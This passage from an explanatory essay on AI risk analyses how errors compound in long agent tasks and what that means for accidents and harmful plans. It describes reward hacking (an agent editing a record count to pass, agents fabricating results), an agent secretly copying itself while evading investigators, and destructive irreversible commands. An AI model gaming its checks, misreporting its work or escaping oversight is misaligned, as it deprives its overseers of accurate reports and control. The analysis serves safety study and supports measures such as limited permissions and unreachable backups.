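Hägele and colleagues make an important exception to their own forecast. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what people intended.

Suppose developers reward the migration agent whenever the final record count matches the original. An agent that miscounts deviates from the training objective, while one that edits the count to match satisfies it perfectly, because the objective was wrong. AI researchers call editing the count in this way reward hacking.

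Greater ability should reduce both random errors and deviations from the training objective, but it doesn't correct the objective. A weak agent might edit the count clumsily in some runs and forget to in others, while a strong one would do it every time. The researchers therefore worry that when developers specify a goal badly, the bias from the objective itself would cause most of the errors in very capable models. Their failures would then become more coherent, which is the opposite of the general forecast.

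They believe their own tests contained no serious mistakes of this kind, since each had a definite right answer or a set of software tests. Many real jobs have neither, so developers often rely on raters, who miss some errors. The agents that fabricated results and passed may be early examples of reward hacking. So the forecast of accidents is most plausible for goals that developers can specify precisely. The forecast also leads the researchers to recommend more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals, and relatively less on restraining a perfect optimiser.

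### Would a harmful plan fail too?

Errors compound in a long harmful plan just as they do in a long useful one. With 99.9% accuracy per step and no recovery, an agent completes 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time, whether it is migrating a database or secretly copying itself to other computers. But once agents can reliably finish useful projects of 10,000 steps, compounding alone is no longer a reason to expect them to fail at a harmful project of the same length and difficulty.

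A harmful plan has the extra difficulty that people try to stop it. In the earlier recovery model, where one error in 21 was fatal, an agent with a 1% error rate had an even chance of surviving about 1,500 steps. If opponents make one error in three fatal, for instance because an investigator notices it, the figure drops to about 200 steps. Secrecy also makes recovery harder, since the agent can't ask for help or test its plan openly.

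Retries also change the chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds 63% of the time. But if each attempt also has a 10% chance of leading people to shut the system down for good, the chance that it ever succeeds is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. If people rarely catch the system, it can fail many times and still try again. Retrying doesn't help if every attempt makes the same fatal mistake.

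Many copies of a model can make many attempts at once and check one another's work, but these efforts serve a single plan only if the copies have roughly the same goal. If 1,000 copies each push equally hard in a random direction, their combined push is typically about 32 times that of one copy, compared with 1,000 times if they all push the same way. Goals that differ at random between copies would therefore be much less dangerous than one wrong goal that all of them acquired in training. The hot mess theory, if true, would be most reassuring about this risk of many copies working toward the same wrong goal.

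An agent can cause an accident without any plan to do so. A data migration succeeds only if the agent gets every essential step right, but a single wrong command can destroy the data. Suppose that one in ten errors made by the agent with 99.9% accuracy does irreversible damage.

| Steps | Chance of no errors | Chance of some irreversible damage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10% |
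| 10,000 | 0.005% | 63% |

The compounding errors that make long plans fail also make lasting damage more likely. Most such damage would be local, like a lost database. Whether an accident could become a catastrophe depends on what the agent controls. An agent that runs a power grid or a laboratory could do far more harm with one wrong command. A plan that fails halfway can also leave the effects of its first steps in place, such as a disabled safety system.

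Sohl-Dickstein argued that incoherent systems are less likely to surprise people, because their faults will be obvious at every stage of development. That is probably true of frequent faults, but rare ones may go unnoticed. An agent that does irreversible damage once in 10,000 steps, on average, would do none in a 1,000-step test about 90% of the time. In the study that introduced Scout, agents never detected their own error in 38.5% of runs, and many failed runs ended on a step that looked correct.

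Limited permissions and backups that the agent can't reach reduce the damage from all four failures in the migration example, whatever the agent is trying to do. Self-correction, however, helps the agent meet whatever standard it is using, even a wrong one. The agent with the altered note checks its work, finds a few inactive accounts that it missed, and deletes them too. If the cost-cutting agent can catch 90% of its own errors, it can carry out a plan about ten times as long, just as an honest agent can. A check helps the company only if it compares the result with what the company wanted and the agent can't alter that comparison.
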